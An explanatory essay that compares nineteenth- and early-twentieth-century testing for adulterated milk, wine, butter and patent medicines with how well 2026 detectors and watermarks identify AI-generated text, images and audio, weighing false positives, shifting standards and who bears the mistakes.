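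In autumn 1905 the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams published a series in *Collier's* magazine on patent medicines, remedies sold over the counter with secret ingredients. Many contained alcohol or opiates. Adams wrote that Americans would spend about $75 million on them that year and swallow "an appalling amount of opiates and narcotics". Another *Collier's* article showed how the makers used their advertising to influence newspapers, some of which lobbied against regulation. Women's groups and other consumers sent Congress large numbers of petitions, and Wiley's staff supplied chemical analyses to the campaigners.

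Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) described filthy meat-packing plants in Chicago. Sinclair mainly wanted readers to be angry about the treatment of immigrant workers, but they were more disgusted by the meat. An investigation authorized by the White House confirmed the conditions, according to a history by the FDA, the American food and drug regulator. On 30 June 1906 President Theodore Roosevelt signed a meat inspection law and the Pure Food and Drugs Act. The same history gives Wiley's persistence and coalition-building just as much credit for the second law.

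### Two votes in the Senate

Law and Libecap tried to measure the effect of the press by comparing two Senate votes. In March 1903, 32 per cent of senators voted to consider a bill very similar to the eventual law. In February 1906, about four months after Adams's series began, 71 per cent voted for the law.

For each vote they ran a probit regression, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the probability of a yes vote while holding the others constant. Most of the factors described the senator's state, including the value of patent medicines made per head, the number of doctors, the kind of whiskey produced and the dues residents paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, a reform group. The regressions also included the senator's party and ideology.

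| Interest in the senator's state | 1903 vote | 1906 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Patent medicine makers | Against | No clear effect |
| Blended whiskey makers | Against | No clear effect |
| Straight whiskey makers | For | For |
| Doctors | No clear effect | For (weak evidence) |
| Temperance union | No clear effect | For |

We would expect this if the articles had made it politically risky for senators to side with medicine makers. Straight whiskey producers, who wanted the law to hurt their cheaper blended rivals, kept their influence throughout, so commercial motives remained.

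The evidence is suggestive at best. The 1903 vote was only about whether to take up a bill, and a senator might refuse that for reasons unrelated to food. Comparing two votes three years apart also can't separate the effect of the press from everything else that changed. The patent medicine coefficient lost statistical significance as it shrank from −0.73 to −0.20, but the standard errors were 0.31 and 0.22, so chance could easily account for the difference. The same is true of the temperance union's apparent gain. *The Jungle* came out as a book only around the time of the second vote, so Adams is the more likely influence on the Senate.

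Law and Libecap note that magazines sold copies by shocking their readers and that Wiley stood to gain a bigger bureau. They caution that the voting pattern would look the same whether journalists had informed the public or manipulated it. Journalists probably did some of both, since the opiates were real but the claims of mass poisoning by food had little support. Patent medicines were the main target of the outcry, yet the government never managed to regulate them effectively under the 1906 Act.

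### Warnings and corrections today

A general warning about misinformation, like the newspaper report that most milk is watered, may make people more suspicious without helping them tell which items are false.

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair, Busam and colleagues, 2020) compared general and specific warnings. Some participants read a general warning about misleading articles before rating headlines, while others saw tags such as "Rated false" on particular headlines. Both modestly reduced belief in false headlines. The general warning also reduced belief in true headlines, but the tags did not change belief in true headlines that were untagged.

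The results for video are worse. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that warnings about deepfakes did not help people spot manipulated political videos, but made them more likely to think real videos were fake.

That is a bad trade-off when most content is genuine. In the earlier example, 200 of the feed's 1,000 videos are AI-generated. If a warning leads viewers to reject an extra 5 per cent of each kind, they will reject 10 more fakes and 40 more real videos.

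Specific corrections can have the same side effect. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. Perhaps a fact-check of one story reminds readers that other stories could be false. If so, specific and general warnings differ only in degree.

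These experiments predate the best current video generators, but their results are consistent with the apparent growth in distrust of real speech that Müller and Choong reported in 2026.

Rating publishers is closer to what *The Lancet* did, but the main field experiment on it had disappointing results. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*, Aslett, Guess, Bonneau and colleagues (2022) gave people a browser tool that showed reliability ratings for news sites in their social feeds and search results. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much low-quality news people read. There were signs of improvement among those who had been reading the most of it, the group that most needed to improve.

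Corrections attached to a particular post do better at limiting its spread. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin, Ugander and colleagues (2025) studied Community Notes, the system on X that lets users add corrections to posts. Reposts and likes fell by almost half after a note appeared. The effect over a post's whole life was much smaller, because many people had shared it before the note was added.

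A late correction was less of a problem for Hassall, because a baker who used alum one month would probably be selling bread at the same address the next. American medicine sellers were harder to shame, since many were fly-by-night operators. People who post fakes from anonymous accounts are more like the medicine sellers, and can open a new account in minutes.

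## Could laboratories tell genuine food from false?

Hassall could prove that coffee was adulterated by finding chicory in it, because genuine coffee contains none. Watering was harder to prove in milk, because genuine milk is already about 88 per cent water. An analyst had to show that a sample contained too much water, which required both an accurate measurement and reliable knowledge of the composition of genuine milk. Chemists could measure milk well by the 1890s, but they argued for much longer about what genuine milk contains.

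### The lactometer

The cheapest test was to float a lactometer, a weighted float with a scale, in the milk. John Dicas of Liverpool began selling the device in about 1800. It sinks deeper in lighter liquids, so the scale gives the milk's specific gravity, its weight relative to an equal volume of water. Cow's milk averages about 1.032, and normal samples fall between 1.029 and 1.035.

A gallon of water weighs 10 pounds and a gallon of average milk weighs 10.32, so the milk has a specific gravity of 1.032. If a dealer adds one gallon of water to ten gallons of milk, the specific gravity drops to 1.029, which could just pass as genuine. A second gallon lowers it to 1.027, too low to pass.

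A dealer can get round this by skimming a gallon of cream from ten gallons of milk and replacing it with a gallon of water. Cream is lighter than the rest of the milk and weighs, on average, about the same as water.

| Stage | Volume | Weight | Lactometer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole milk | 10 gallons | 103.2 lb | 1.032 |
| After removing a gallon of cream | 9 gallons | 93.2 lb | 1.036 |
| After adding a gallon of water | 10 gallons | 103.2 lb | 1.032 |

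The reading is back to its original value, although most of the butterfat is gone. The same weakness could hurt honest sellers, because exceptionally rich milk contains so much cream that it can look watered. Wanklyn, whose strict tests of London milk appeared earlier, wrote in 1874 that "there hardly ever was an instrument which has so utterly failed" (quoted by Atkins in *Laboratories, laws and the career of a commodity*).

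Antonio Meucci, an inventor in New York, described the skimming trick in an 1875 patent, *Improvement in methods of testing milk*, and complained that people generally still trusted the lactometer. He proposed curdling the milk with chemicals and measuring the solids, but he wrongly assumed that pure milk always contains nearly the same amount of solids.

The lactometer detected crude fraud. The average London sample from before 1872, with a third of its cream removed and added water making up a quarter of its volume, would have read about 1.025. But a dealer could raise that reading by adding sugar, which also improved the taste.

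Other simple instruments were no better. The creamometer was a marked tube that showed how much cream rose when milk was left to stand, but this amount varies even in genuine milk. The lactoscope measured how opaque the milk was, and its readings changed with the size of the fat globules. Some institutions still relied on such instruments in 1890, when the Medical Officer of Health for Battersea warned that they gave "very illusory results". A large public establishment there had received milk with at least 23 per cent of its fat missing.

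### Measuring the fat

From the 1870s chemists could measure the fat directly, though not always accurately. Around 1885 they found that Wanklyn's method, then the best available, underestimated fat and overestimated the other solids. Some sellers may therefore have been wrongly accused of skimming their milk. By 1901 an official committee could list eight main methods.

Most of these tests needed a trained chemist. Stephen Babcock, a chemist at the University of Wisconsin, announced a much simpler one in 1890. The university's dean had told him that honest farmers were no longer taking their milk to the creameries, according to American Heritage's *1890 one hundred years ago*. Akerlof's model would predict this, because a creamery that pays the same for every gallon gives the best deal to farmers who water their milk.

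Driscoll (2013), in *Simplicity, Simplicity, Simplicity*, describes how the test worked. The operator put 17.6 cubic centimetres of milk into a flask with a thin neck and added 17.5 of sulphuric acid, which dissolved the proteins and freed the fat. Five minutes in a centrifuge brought the fat to the top. The operator then added hot water and spun the flask for another minute, so that the fat floated up into the neck. Using marks on the neck, the operator could read the fat as a percentage of the milk without any calculation. The skimmed and watered milk in the table above would have shown roughly 1 per cent fat instead of nearly 4.

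Waiting for the centrifuge could still slow a busy laboratory. A later version added amyl alcohol to separate the fat more efficiently, and the similar Gerber test eventually prevailed because its apparatus was more convenient. Dairies and officials wanted fast, cheap results and often gave up some precision to get them.

### One sample, three certificates

An analyst who measures the fat in milk can judge whether it has been adulterated only by comparing the result with a standard for genuine milk. AI detectors also require examples known to be genuine, which is why Visokay and colleagues checked theirs on webpages from before 2022.

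A prosecution in 1897 shows how much the standard mattered. An inspector divided each sample into three parts, one for the public analyst, one for the seller and one to keep in case of a dispute. All three parts of sample No. 53, bought in the London parish of St James's, Westminster, eventually went to chemists. The parish's Medical Officer of Health published their results side by side.

| Chemist | Total solids | Fat | Other solids | Added water certified |
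|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Edmunds, public analyst | 10.94% | 2.69% | 8.25% | 12% |
| The seller's analyst | 10.86% | 3.14% | 7.72% | At least 9% |
| Government laboratory | 10.87% | 2.67% | 8.20% | At least 3% |

The three agreed on total solids to within a tenth of a percentage point. Edmunds rounded his figure up to 11 per cent, in the seller's favour, and compared it with 12.5 per cent, which he took to be the figure for good average milk. Eleven is 88 per cent of 12.5, so he certified 12 per cent added water. The government chemists ignored the fat and compared the other solids, 8.20 per cent, with 8.5 per cent, the least they would accept in genuine milk, which gave about 3.5 per cent added water. By their standard, Edmunds's measurements would have given just under 3 per cent.

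In this case the disagreement came from the chemistry. The seller's analyst also used 8.5 but counted more of the solids as fat, which left less of the other solids and made the milk look more watered.

Both standards made sense, but they measured different things. Edmunds's figure measured how far the milk fell short of what a customer would normally get. The government's figure was the least water anyone could have added, assuming the cow had given the poorest milk the government laboratory would pass. The laboratory didn't state on its certificate which standard it had used, and Edmunds had to write several letters to find out.

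The sample was also six weeks old when the government finished testing it, and milk loses solids as it decomposes. The laboratory first certified that it had allowed for this, then told Edmunds that it had made "practically no addition", and finally that it had made none. The magistrate convicted the seller and set a fine of ten shillings. But because of the government certificate, the parish had to pay its own costs, as Edmunds reported in the *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for St James's, Westminster*.

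### Somerset House and thin milk

The government chemists had this influence because the 1875 Act made the Inland Revenue laboratory at Somerset House in London a court of appeal for disputed analyses. They wanted above all to avoid false positives. Cows give thin milk in the mornings, early in lactation and when farmers feed them on brewers' grains, and the chemists did not want anyone convicted for selling it. Until 1894 the laboratory accepted milk with only 2.5 per cent fat. The Society of Public Analysts, founded in 1874, started with the same minimum but later raised its own to 3 per cent.

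Bell, who ran the government laboratory, had good evidence that milk varied. He collected milk from 235 cows, each milked in front of a responsible witness. The fat ranged from 1.92 to 6.87 per cent and averaged 3.83. The other solids ranged from 8.00 to 11.27 per cent and averaged 9.00.

Edmunds replied that if courts accepted milk as poor as the worst of these, "it would always be safe to add 30 %" of water to average milk. That figure is about right if a court accepted Bell's lowest fat and lowest other solids together. If the court judged by the other solids alone, a dealer could have added only about an eighth. Edmunds's better argument was that St James's had no cowhouses, so its milk came from whole herds, and one poor cow makes little difference to a herd's mixed milk. Bell's own 24 samples of herd milk averaged 13.22 per cent solids, above the 12.5 that Edmunds used.

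A low standard protects farmers whose cows give poor milk, but it also lets dealers remove fat from ordinary milk. With a minimum of 2.5 per cent fat, someone who bought milk of Bell's average quality could remove more than a third of the fat and still pass.

Atkins reports that the Somerset House laboratory disagreed with the public analyst in a quarter of the cases referred to it between 1875 and 1894. Stanziani and Atkins, in *From Laboratory Expertise to Litigation*, report that Somerset House prevailed in "as many as a half" of milk cases. It could overturn a result only where it disagreed, so the two figures can't both be averages for the same cases. The half is probably a high figure for milk alone or for particular years.

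Neither number shows how often public analysts were wrong, because sellers presumably appealed when they thought they could win. If 1,000 sellers received bad results, 20 appealed and 10 won, Somerset House would have overturned half of the appealed results but only 1 per cent of all the bad results. Some reversals also came from Somerset House's lower standard rather than from mistakes in the public analysts' measurements.

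The public analysts quarrelled bitterly with the government chemists, whom they considered less qualified than themselves. In 1894 the editor of *Food and Sanitation*, a trade paper, declared that "scientifically the Somerset House chemists are dead". F. J. Lloyd, a chemist who advised two dairy trade bodies, told a parliamentary committee in 1896 that the low standards had caused an "enormous amount of adulteration". Atkins points out that these bodies had no interest in exaggerating the problem, though honest dairies could gain from a rule that hurt cheaper rivals.

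The low standards also discouraged prosecutions before they reached court. In 1892 Edmunds had a case against a butter seller, but another London analyst certified that the butter could be genuine under the Somerset House standard, so Edmunds advised the parish to withdraw the summons.

Parliament eventually took the decision about what counted as genuine milk away from the chemists. The *Sale of Food and Drugs Act, 1899* allowed the Board of Agriculture to set limits below which a court would presume that milk was not genuine, unless the seller proved otherwise. The board's committee recommended figures that included 12 per cent total solids and 3.25 per cent fat, according to the Medical Officer of Health for Strand District, London. The minister, Hanbury, chose lower minimums of 3 per cent fat and 8.5 per cent other solids, which he announced in June 1901 (Hansard, 1901). The rules took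 effect on 1 September, according to the Medical Officer of Health for the City of London.

In principle, a farmer whose milk fell below the legal limits could "appeal to the cow" by having the herd tested. Barham, a committee member who wrote a dissenting report, objected that the tests would come too late and that nobody could easily trace milk to a herd, let alone to one animal. He also thought that presuming guilt went against the traditions of English law. In practice, the courts treated the limits as fixed minimums.

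### The Paris laboratory

Paris founded a laboratory in 1878 to test food for the police alone, but traders and consumers protested, and two years later it opened to the public. In 1881 it carried out 6,517 analyses. Of these, 3,958 were free, private customers paid for 378, and the other 2,181 were of samples seized by inspectors. By 1883 the total was almost 15,000.

About half of the samples in 1883 were wine, and many came from publicans and shopkeepers who wanted to protect themselves in case a wholesaler had cheated them. By contrast, inspectors supplied 3,667 of the 4,172 milk samples, and the public brought in only about 500. The laboratory therefore helped traders check their suppliers at least as much as it helped families check their shops.

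Wine posed the same problem as milk, but worse. The laboratory set upper and lower limits for several components and presumed that any wine outside them was adulterated, but traders objected that unadulterated wine from a bad vintage could fail. Charles Girard, the director, answered that his staff also tasted wines, particularly the best ones. Even so, they could not detect added water if it made up less than 20 per cent of the volume. A merchant could add nearly 20 litres of water to 80 litres of wine without much risk, and have almost a quarter more to sell.

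The choice of instrument could also decide whether a product was legal. France banned wine with more than two grams of plaster per litre in 1880, but growers in the south protested and the government delayed the ban. Experts who investigated in 1886 had two ways of measuring plaster, one patented by Louis Pasteur and the other by Berthelot and Fleurieu. Most of the disputed wine would have been legal by Pasteur's method and illegal by the other, and the scientists could not agree on how to choose between them.

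French officials responded by making more modest claims about what the laboratory could show. The prefect of police described its results as grounds for suspicion, not proof. An analysis might show that wine had been watered down, but not whether the grower, the wholesaler or the publican had done it. In the 1890s some judges doubted whether they should use the results even as a hint. A commission of scientists set up in 1896 recommended standard methods but agreed that a court also needed letters, accounts and witnesses to establish guilt.

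The courts' final refusal to consider the Paris laboratory's analyses had more to do with politics. After the fraud law of 1905, the Ministry of Agriculture created an anti-fraud service and fixed the methods of analysis by decree. The laboratory rejected those methods and would not submit to the new service. The ministry then denied it official status, and the courts stopped considering its analyses. Stanziani and Atkins connect this to a wider shift of power from French cities to the central government, so the courts' refusal is weak evidence that the laboratory's chemistry was bad.

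### How dealers beat the tests

Once courts judged milk by its fat and its other solids, water was a poor adulterant, because it lowered both. Separated milk, from which a machine had removed nearly all the cream, lowered only the fat. A dealer could mix 79 gallons of average whole milk with 21 gallons of separated milk, and the mixture would still contain just over 3 per cent fat, with the other solids hardly changed. The same amount of water would have cut the other solids to about 7 per cent, well under the limit.

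The trade called this "toning", and some dealers used condensed milk instead. The medical officer for Islington, in north London, wrote in 1908 that detectable adulteration had never been lower, but doubted whether adulteration itself had fallen. His doubt is hard to check because carefully toned milk passed the test, so the evidence for how common it was comes mostly from people who knew the trade. When dealers misjudged the mixture and fell slightly short, few magistrates would convict if there was reasonable doubt, and those who did often imposed only a nominal fine.

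Makers of preservatives went further and designed a product to defeat a particular test. From the mid-1890s dairymen kept milk from souring with formalin, a solution of formaldehyde, which chemists could detect with the Hehner test. Atkins reports that a preservative called Mystin was only 0.30 per cent formaldehyde. Its makers added peppermint to mask the smell and 9.85 per cent sodium nitrite to defeat the Hehner test. Government chemists discovered this by analysing Mystin directly, and published the recipe in 1912.

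### What settled the argument

By 1914 the dispute between the public analysts and the government laboratory had become much less heated, in large part because chemists had finally tested enough milk. Early arguments about what cows produce had often relied on a few small and perhaps unusual herds. From 1881 the Aylesbury Dairy Company, a large London firm, tested between 10,000 and 20,000 samples a year. Henry Droop Richmond, its analyst for twenty years, processed 330,000 and wrote the standard textbook. In Dublin the public analyst, Charles Cameron, tested 100,000 over four decades.

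The company's figures were biased towards good milk, because it bought only milk produced under good conditions and its chemists rarely saw milk from badly fed cows. Atkins could not establish which breeds its suppliers kept, which matters because Channel Island cows give richer milk than Friesians. Local authorities' figures had the opposite bias, because their inspectors looked for likely cheats. The quality of milk in an ordinary shop was probably somewhere in between.

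Companies tested milk mainly to check that farmers were not cheating them, but doing so much of the testing also gave them a large say in what counted as genuine. In the 1880s and 1890s the big dairies informally settled on minimums of 3 per cent fat and 9 per cent other solids, the same limits that New Jersey made law in 1882 and New York in 1884. The British limits of 1901 were close to these. Some firms set higher minimums in their contracts, including Aylesbury, which required 3.25 per cent fat, so the new rules put little burden on them. Companies still dominated testing in 1924, when the London laboratories of one firm, United Dairies, tested seven times as many samples of milk and cream as all the local authorities in England and Wales.

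Farmers and dairies also needed to trust the glassware. The Babcock and Gerber tests for milk fat depended on marks on the neck of a bottle, and by 1900 people were questioning whether manufacturers had placed those marks correctly. Because of a misplaced mark, a court could convict an honest seller, or a butter factory that paid by fat content could underpay a farmer. The new National Physical Laboratory, which had no stake in the price of milk, began checking the bottles, and the fees became an important part of its early income.

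Lawyers attacked methods they could make look uncertain, so laboratories slowly learned to use ones that magistrates already accepted and to keep records that would stand up to cross-examination. The French government set the methods by decree, while in Britain they emerged from years of prosecutions and appeals, in which courts also acquitted some guilty sellers and convicted some innocent ones.

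Honest farmers could still break the rules. Figures from 1957 and 1958 show that a substantial minority unwittingly sent milk below the legal minimum to market for part of every year, and April was the worst month.

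## Can detectors and watermarks identify AI-generated content?

A detector has to compare content with known examples, as public analysts did with milk. A reliable watermark reading shows directly that AI was involved, just as finding chicory in coffee showed that the coffee was not pure. Detectors in 2026 are very accurate on English text written entirely by AI, but they often miss text that AI has only rewritten, and most do badly on pictures that have circulated online. Watermarks can give firmer evidence, but only for content from companies that add them.

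### How a detector works

Most detectors are programs that learn from examples. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, built a series of them for scientific abstracts. They took 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT existed and had 23 language models rewrite each one. They then trained a small language model on about 3,200 originals and their rewrites to score how much any abstract resembled a rewrite. To decide which abstracts the detector should flag, they scored about 31,000 other human abstracts and set a threshold that only 1 per cent of them exceeded.

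Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but lets more AI text through. Somerset House made the same trade with milk.

General-purpose AI models can now identify AI-written text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models one document at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. At list prices, checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram, a commercial detector.

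### How accurate text detectors are

Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-written texts in Desai and colleagues' collection of essays, news, fiction and other writing. Carbon wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 English texts written by people, and Pangram flagged none. One of the study's authors works for Pangram's maker, but the study also found that cheaper general-purpose models did just as well, which does not favour the company.

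*Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports a smaller test in which Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 from recent models. The sample is too small to establish a very low error rate. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human writing would still have a 13 per cent chance of flagging none of the 200 human texts.

Trained detectors can fail abruptly when a new model appears. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on each company's earlier models and tested them on its next one. For 18 of 20 new models, the detectors caught at least 85 per cent of that model's rewrites. But they caught only 27 per cent of those from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 4 per cent of those from Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. Detectors can also fail on older models. Those trained on OpenAI's latest models caught almost none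 of the rewrites by GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

Training on every model does not fully solve this. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialized detectors and flagged an abstract if any one of them did. This caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 12 per cent of the human abstracts, because each detector added its own false positives. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged under 1 per cent of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

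The version of Pangram on sale in September 2026 had a similar trade-off. It wrongly flagged one human abstract in 5,000, but missed 6.5 per cent of GPT-5's rewrites and 80 per cent of Muse-Glimmer's. These results seem hard to reconcile with the 97 per cent in Desai and colleagues' study. They tested a newer version of Pangram, which may be better, but the texts were also different. The 97 per cent is for documents in which AI supplied both the ideas and the words, while the models in Nakajima and Mizuno's study rewrote a person's abstract from a list of its main points.

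### How much AI is too much?

Edmunds and the government chemists disagreed about sample No. 53 partly because they had different standards for genuine milk. Judgements about AI-polished text also depend on the standard used. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals, but after AI had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64 per cent and GPTZero 38 per cent. A journal that bans all use of AI would count those flags as correct, but one that only wants to know whether the authors wrote the paper would count them as false positives.

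A detector's false positive rate can also depend on which verdicts users count as AI. Both companies' tools can return "mixed" as well as "human" or "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for plain "AI" verdicts, but GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts counted too.

GPTZero and Pangram also classify some articles differently. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 500 that Pangram had labeled human. GPTZero labeled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second AI or mixed.

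### Images, video and audio

Image detectors score well on clean test collections. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) reports a detector that was 97 per cent accurate on a standard collection and 86 per cent accurate on a broader one. The pictures people share have often been compressed, resized or screenshotted, and some are real photographs with one small change.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten specialized visual detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The detectors caught an average of 28 per cent of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the photographs. The detector that did best on eight other collections, averaging 95 per cent accuracy, caught only 23 per cent of these AI pictures.

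Small edits are a large part of the difficulty because nearly everything in the altered picture is real. In one case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it to show that a fire hazard was gone.

General-purpose models did better, perhaps because they can draw on general knowledge. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 60 per cent of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of the photographs. Kimi K3 correctly flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign in a wildfire, and its explanation cited both the sign's survival and oddities in the letters and flames. Surrounding text also helped. Gemini caught 78 per cent of the 126 pictures that came with part of the original post, but only 60 per cent of them when the post was cropped out.

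Yu and colleagues could include only documented fakes. Fakes that nobody has exposed may be harder to detect, much as carefully toned milk did not show up in the official figures.

Young and colleagues speculate that proprietary video detectors might reach about 95 per cent accuracy on known generators if nobody has tried to fool them, though this figure is an informed guess rather than a test result. They consider fake audio particularly difficult to detect because languages, accents, recording quality and compression vary so much. Deezer's detector works on finished recordings, which are probably easier to screen than phone calls.

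### What a flag is worth

The share of flagged items that are genuine depends on both the detector and how common AI content is. The table applies three sets of error rates to 10,000 items. The average visual detector catches 27.6 per cent of AI pictures and wrongly flags 11.6 per cent of genuine ones. Gemini catches 60 per cent and wrongly flags 1.6 per cent. The text detector catches 97 per cent and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent, as Gemini 4 Carbon did on Desai and colleagues' English texts.

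| Detector | Share made by AI | AI items flagged | Genuine items flagged | Flagged items that are genuine | Unflagged items that are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average visual detector | 5% | 138 | 1,102 | 89% | 4% |
| Average visual detector | 60% | 1,656 | 464 | 22% | 55% |
| Gemini on images | 5% | 300 | 152 | 34% | 2% |
| Gemini on images | 60% | 3,600 | 64 | 2% | 38% |
| Text detector | 5% | 485 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
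| Text detector | 60% | 5,820 | 0 | Under 0.01% | 4% |

When only 5 per cent of pictures are AI-generated, nearly nine in ten of the pictures that the average visual detector flags are real. When 60 per cent are AI-generated, most of the pictures it flags are too, but so are more than half of those it passes. Flags therefore become more reliable as AI-generated pictures become more common, while passes become less reliable. For the same reason, a pass from a lactometer was weak evidence of pure milk in London in 1871, when most milk there was watered.

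The text detector looks excellent in every row, but only for English text written entirely by humans or entirely by AI. If it missed 80 per cent of the AI items, as Pangram did with Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, 55 per cent of the unflagged texts in the last row would be AI-generated.

### Who bears the mistakes

A writer or photographer whose work is wrongly flagged has to prove that they didn't use AI. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one track of submissions with Pangram and rejected 178 of roughly 970 papers (18.4 per cent) without review. If Pangram wrongly flagged one wholly human paper in 5,000, as in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, the chance that it flagged any such paper in this track was under one in five. The risk was probably higher for people who wrote their own papers and had AI tidy the English, depending on the conference's threshold.

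The very low error rates may not hold for other languages. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that the commercial tool Originality.AI wrongly flagged 8 per cent of human-written Arabic articles. Visokay and colleagues had a similar problem with old bilingual webpages. Nakajima and Mizuno also cite earlier evidence that detectors flag text by non-native writers of English more often.

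When a detector misses AI content, the harm falls on whoever relies on the result, such as an editor or a reader. Young and colleagues point out that as a detector improves, people trust it more, so its remaining mistakes can do more harm. The Paris prefect regarded his laboratory's results as grounds for suspicion, not proof, a view that would suit most image detectors today.

### How a watermark works

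A detector has to find flaws in a system built to imitate people. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) explain in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that a watermark avoids this problem because the company that runs the system adds a signal on purpose.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from several plausible candidates, partly at random. A simple watermark uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half and makes the model choose from one half slightly more often. Someone with the key can then count the favoured words. In ordinary writing, about half the words should be favoured, or 100 in a 200-word passage. The probability of finding 140 or more by chance is less than one in a hundred million. In a 50-word message, the same proportion would be 35 favoured words, and at least that many would occur by chance in about one in 300 messages.

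Watermarks are weak in short texts. They are also weak in computer code, because there are fewer ways to write a correct line of code than a sentence in a story. Editing weakens them further, since each changed word removes some of the evidence. Young and colleagues think text watermarks may be too fragile for many uses.

Pictures, sound and video have much more room for a hidden signal than text does. Some image generators add the signal while creating the picture. Other systems add it afterwards, using one program to change many pixels very slightly so that they encode a number, and a second program to recover the number. Developers can train the two programs together, compressing or distorting the pictures after the first program has changed them, so that the second learns to recover the number from damaged copies.

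In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested 39 watermark configurations for images, audio and video against routine processing such as compression, resizing and cropping. PixelSeal gave the best balance of quality and durability for images and video, and AudioSeal did so for audio. They also tested fingerprints, which are short codes that software computes from an image and looks up in a registry of originals. On one set of altered images, at least one of the two methods worked for 69 per cent of copies.

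Watermark readers also produce false positives. The readers for TrustMark, a family of image watermarks, detected a mark in 6 to 15 per cent of unmarked images. Checking for one particular number is much less likely to give a false positive, and Kazempourradi and colleagues set that test so that a chance match should happen at most once in a million.

Even a correctly read watermark needs interpretation. One picture in Yu and colleagues' collection shows an arrival at a hospital. An investigation reported that the picture had an invisible watermark, and the post disclosed that AI had enhanced it. The watermark is evidence that AI processed the picture, but it does not show that the arrival was made up.

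### Who can read the marks

Google adds a watermark called SynthID to the output of its commercial AI products. Reading a watermark requires the right software and often a secret key. According to Young and colleagues, a company can keep its watermark reader for its own staff, license it to trusted groups such as journalists and social media platforms, or release it to everyone. A public reader is the most useful option for someone with a suspicious picture, but it also helps forgers check their work. Young and colleagues therefore recommend extra safeguards before a company releases one.

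There are also many different watermarks. In September 2026, the C2PA's list of methods for recovering a lost provenance record included 44. If a newspaper checked every picture for all 44, and each check had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly finding a watermark in an unmarked picture, 4.3 per cent of unmarked pictures would be flagged at least once.

### Sesame oil in margarine

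Manufacturers once had to add a tracer ingredient to margarine so that chemists could detect margarine in butter. In March 1897 the Belgian chemist Leon Crismer told colleagues that they could not prove that butter contained margarine if the margarine share was below 35 per cent. He expected this to continue until somebody found a substance in margarine that was easy to detect and hard to remove (Deelstra, Thorburn Burns and Walker, *The adulteration of food, lessons from the past*, 2014).

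Three months later, Germany's law of 15 June 1897 required margarine to contain an additive that would make it easier to recognize by chemical tests without harming its quality or colour. On 4 July the Federal Council chose sesame oil, which had to make up at least 10 per cent of the product's fats and oils. König (1906), in the German laboratory handbook *Die Untersuchung landwirtschaftlich und gewerblich wichtiger Stoffe*, reprints both rules.

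In the official test, a chemist melted the butterfat, added a little furfural solution and some hydrochloric acid, and shook the mixture for half a minute. If the acid that settled at the bottom was red and stayed red, there was sesame oil in the butter. Some food dyes also turned red in acid, so the chemist had to wash those out first.

To check that manufacturers had added enough sesame oil, chemists diluted the margarine's fat twentyfold and tested it again. At that dilution, a lawful margarine contained half a per cent of sesame oil. If the colour still showed, the test could detect as little as 5 per cent of German margarine in butter, down from 35 per cent.

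It is unclear how much fraud this prevented. Dealers could still pass the colour test by mixing coconut fat directly into butter, because coconut fat contains no sesame oil. König noted in 1906 that adulteration of butter with coconut fat had grown in recent years.

Belgium adopted the idea in 1900, requiring margarine to contain 5 per cent sesame oil and a little potato flour. An earlier commission had voted down phenolphthalein, which is easy to detect but is also a laxative. Dutch manufacturers and delegates resisted any tracer, and the Belgian chemist Jules Wauters argued that without an international agreement people would keep mixing margarine into butter.

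At the Dutch border, Belgian inspectors relied on an older test that measured the fatty acids in butter. In 1904, 60 per cent of imported butter scored below 25, while samples taken directly from producers averaged 30 to 32. That suggests widespread fraud, but scores for genuine butter varied, and the courts acquitted most of the accused.

Chemists eventually learned to find foreign fat without a tracer. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 273/2008* (2008) sets out a method that detects vegetable and animal fats in butter, with false positives mainly for milk from individual cows or from herds on unusual feed. But chemists had a century to study butterfat, which changed little, while developers of AI content detectors have to keep up with new models every few months.

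### Why a missing mark proves nothing

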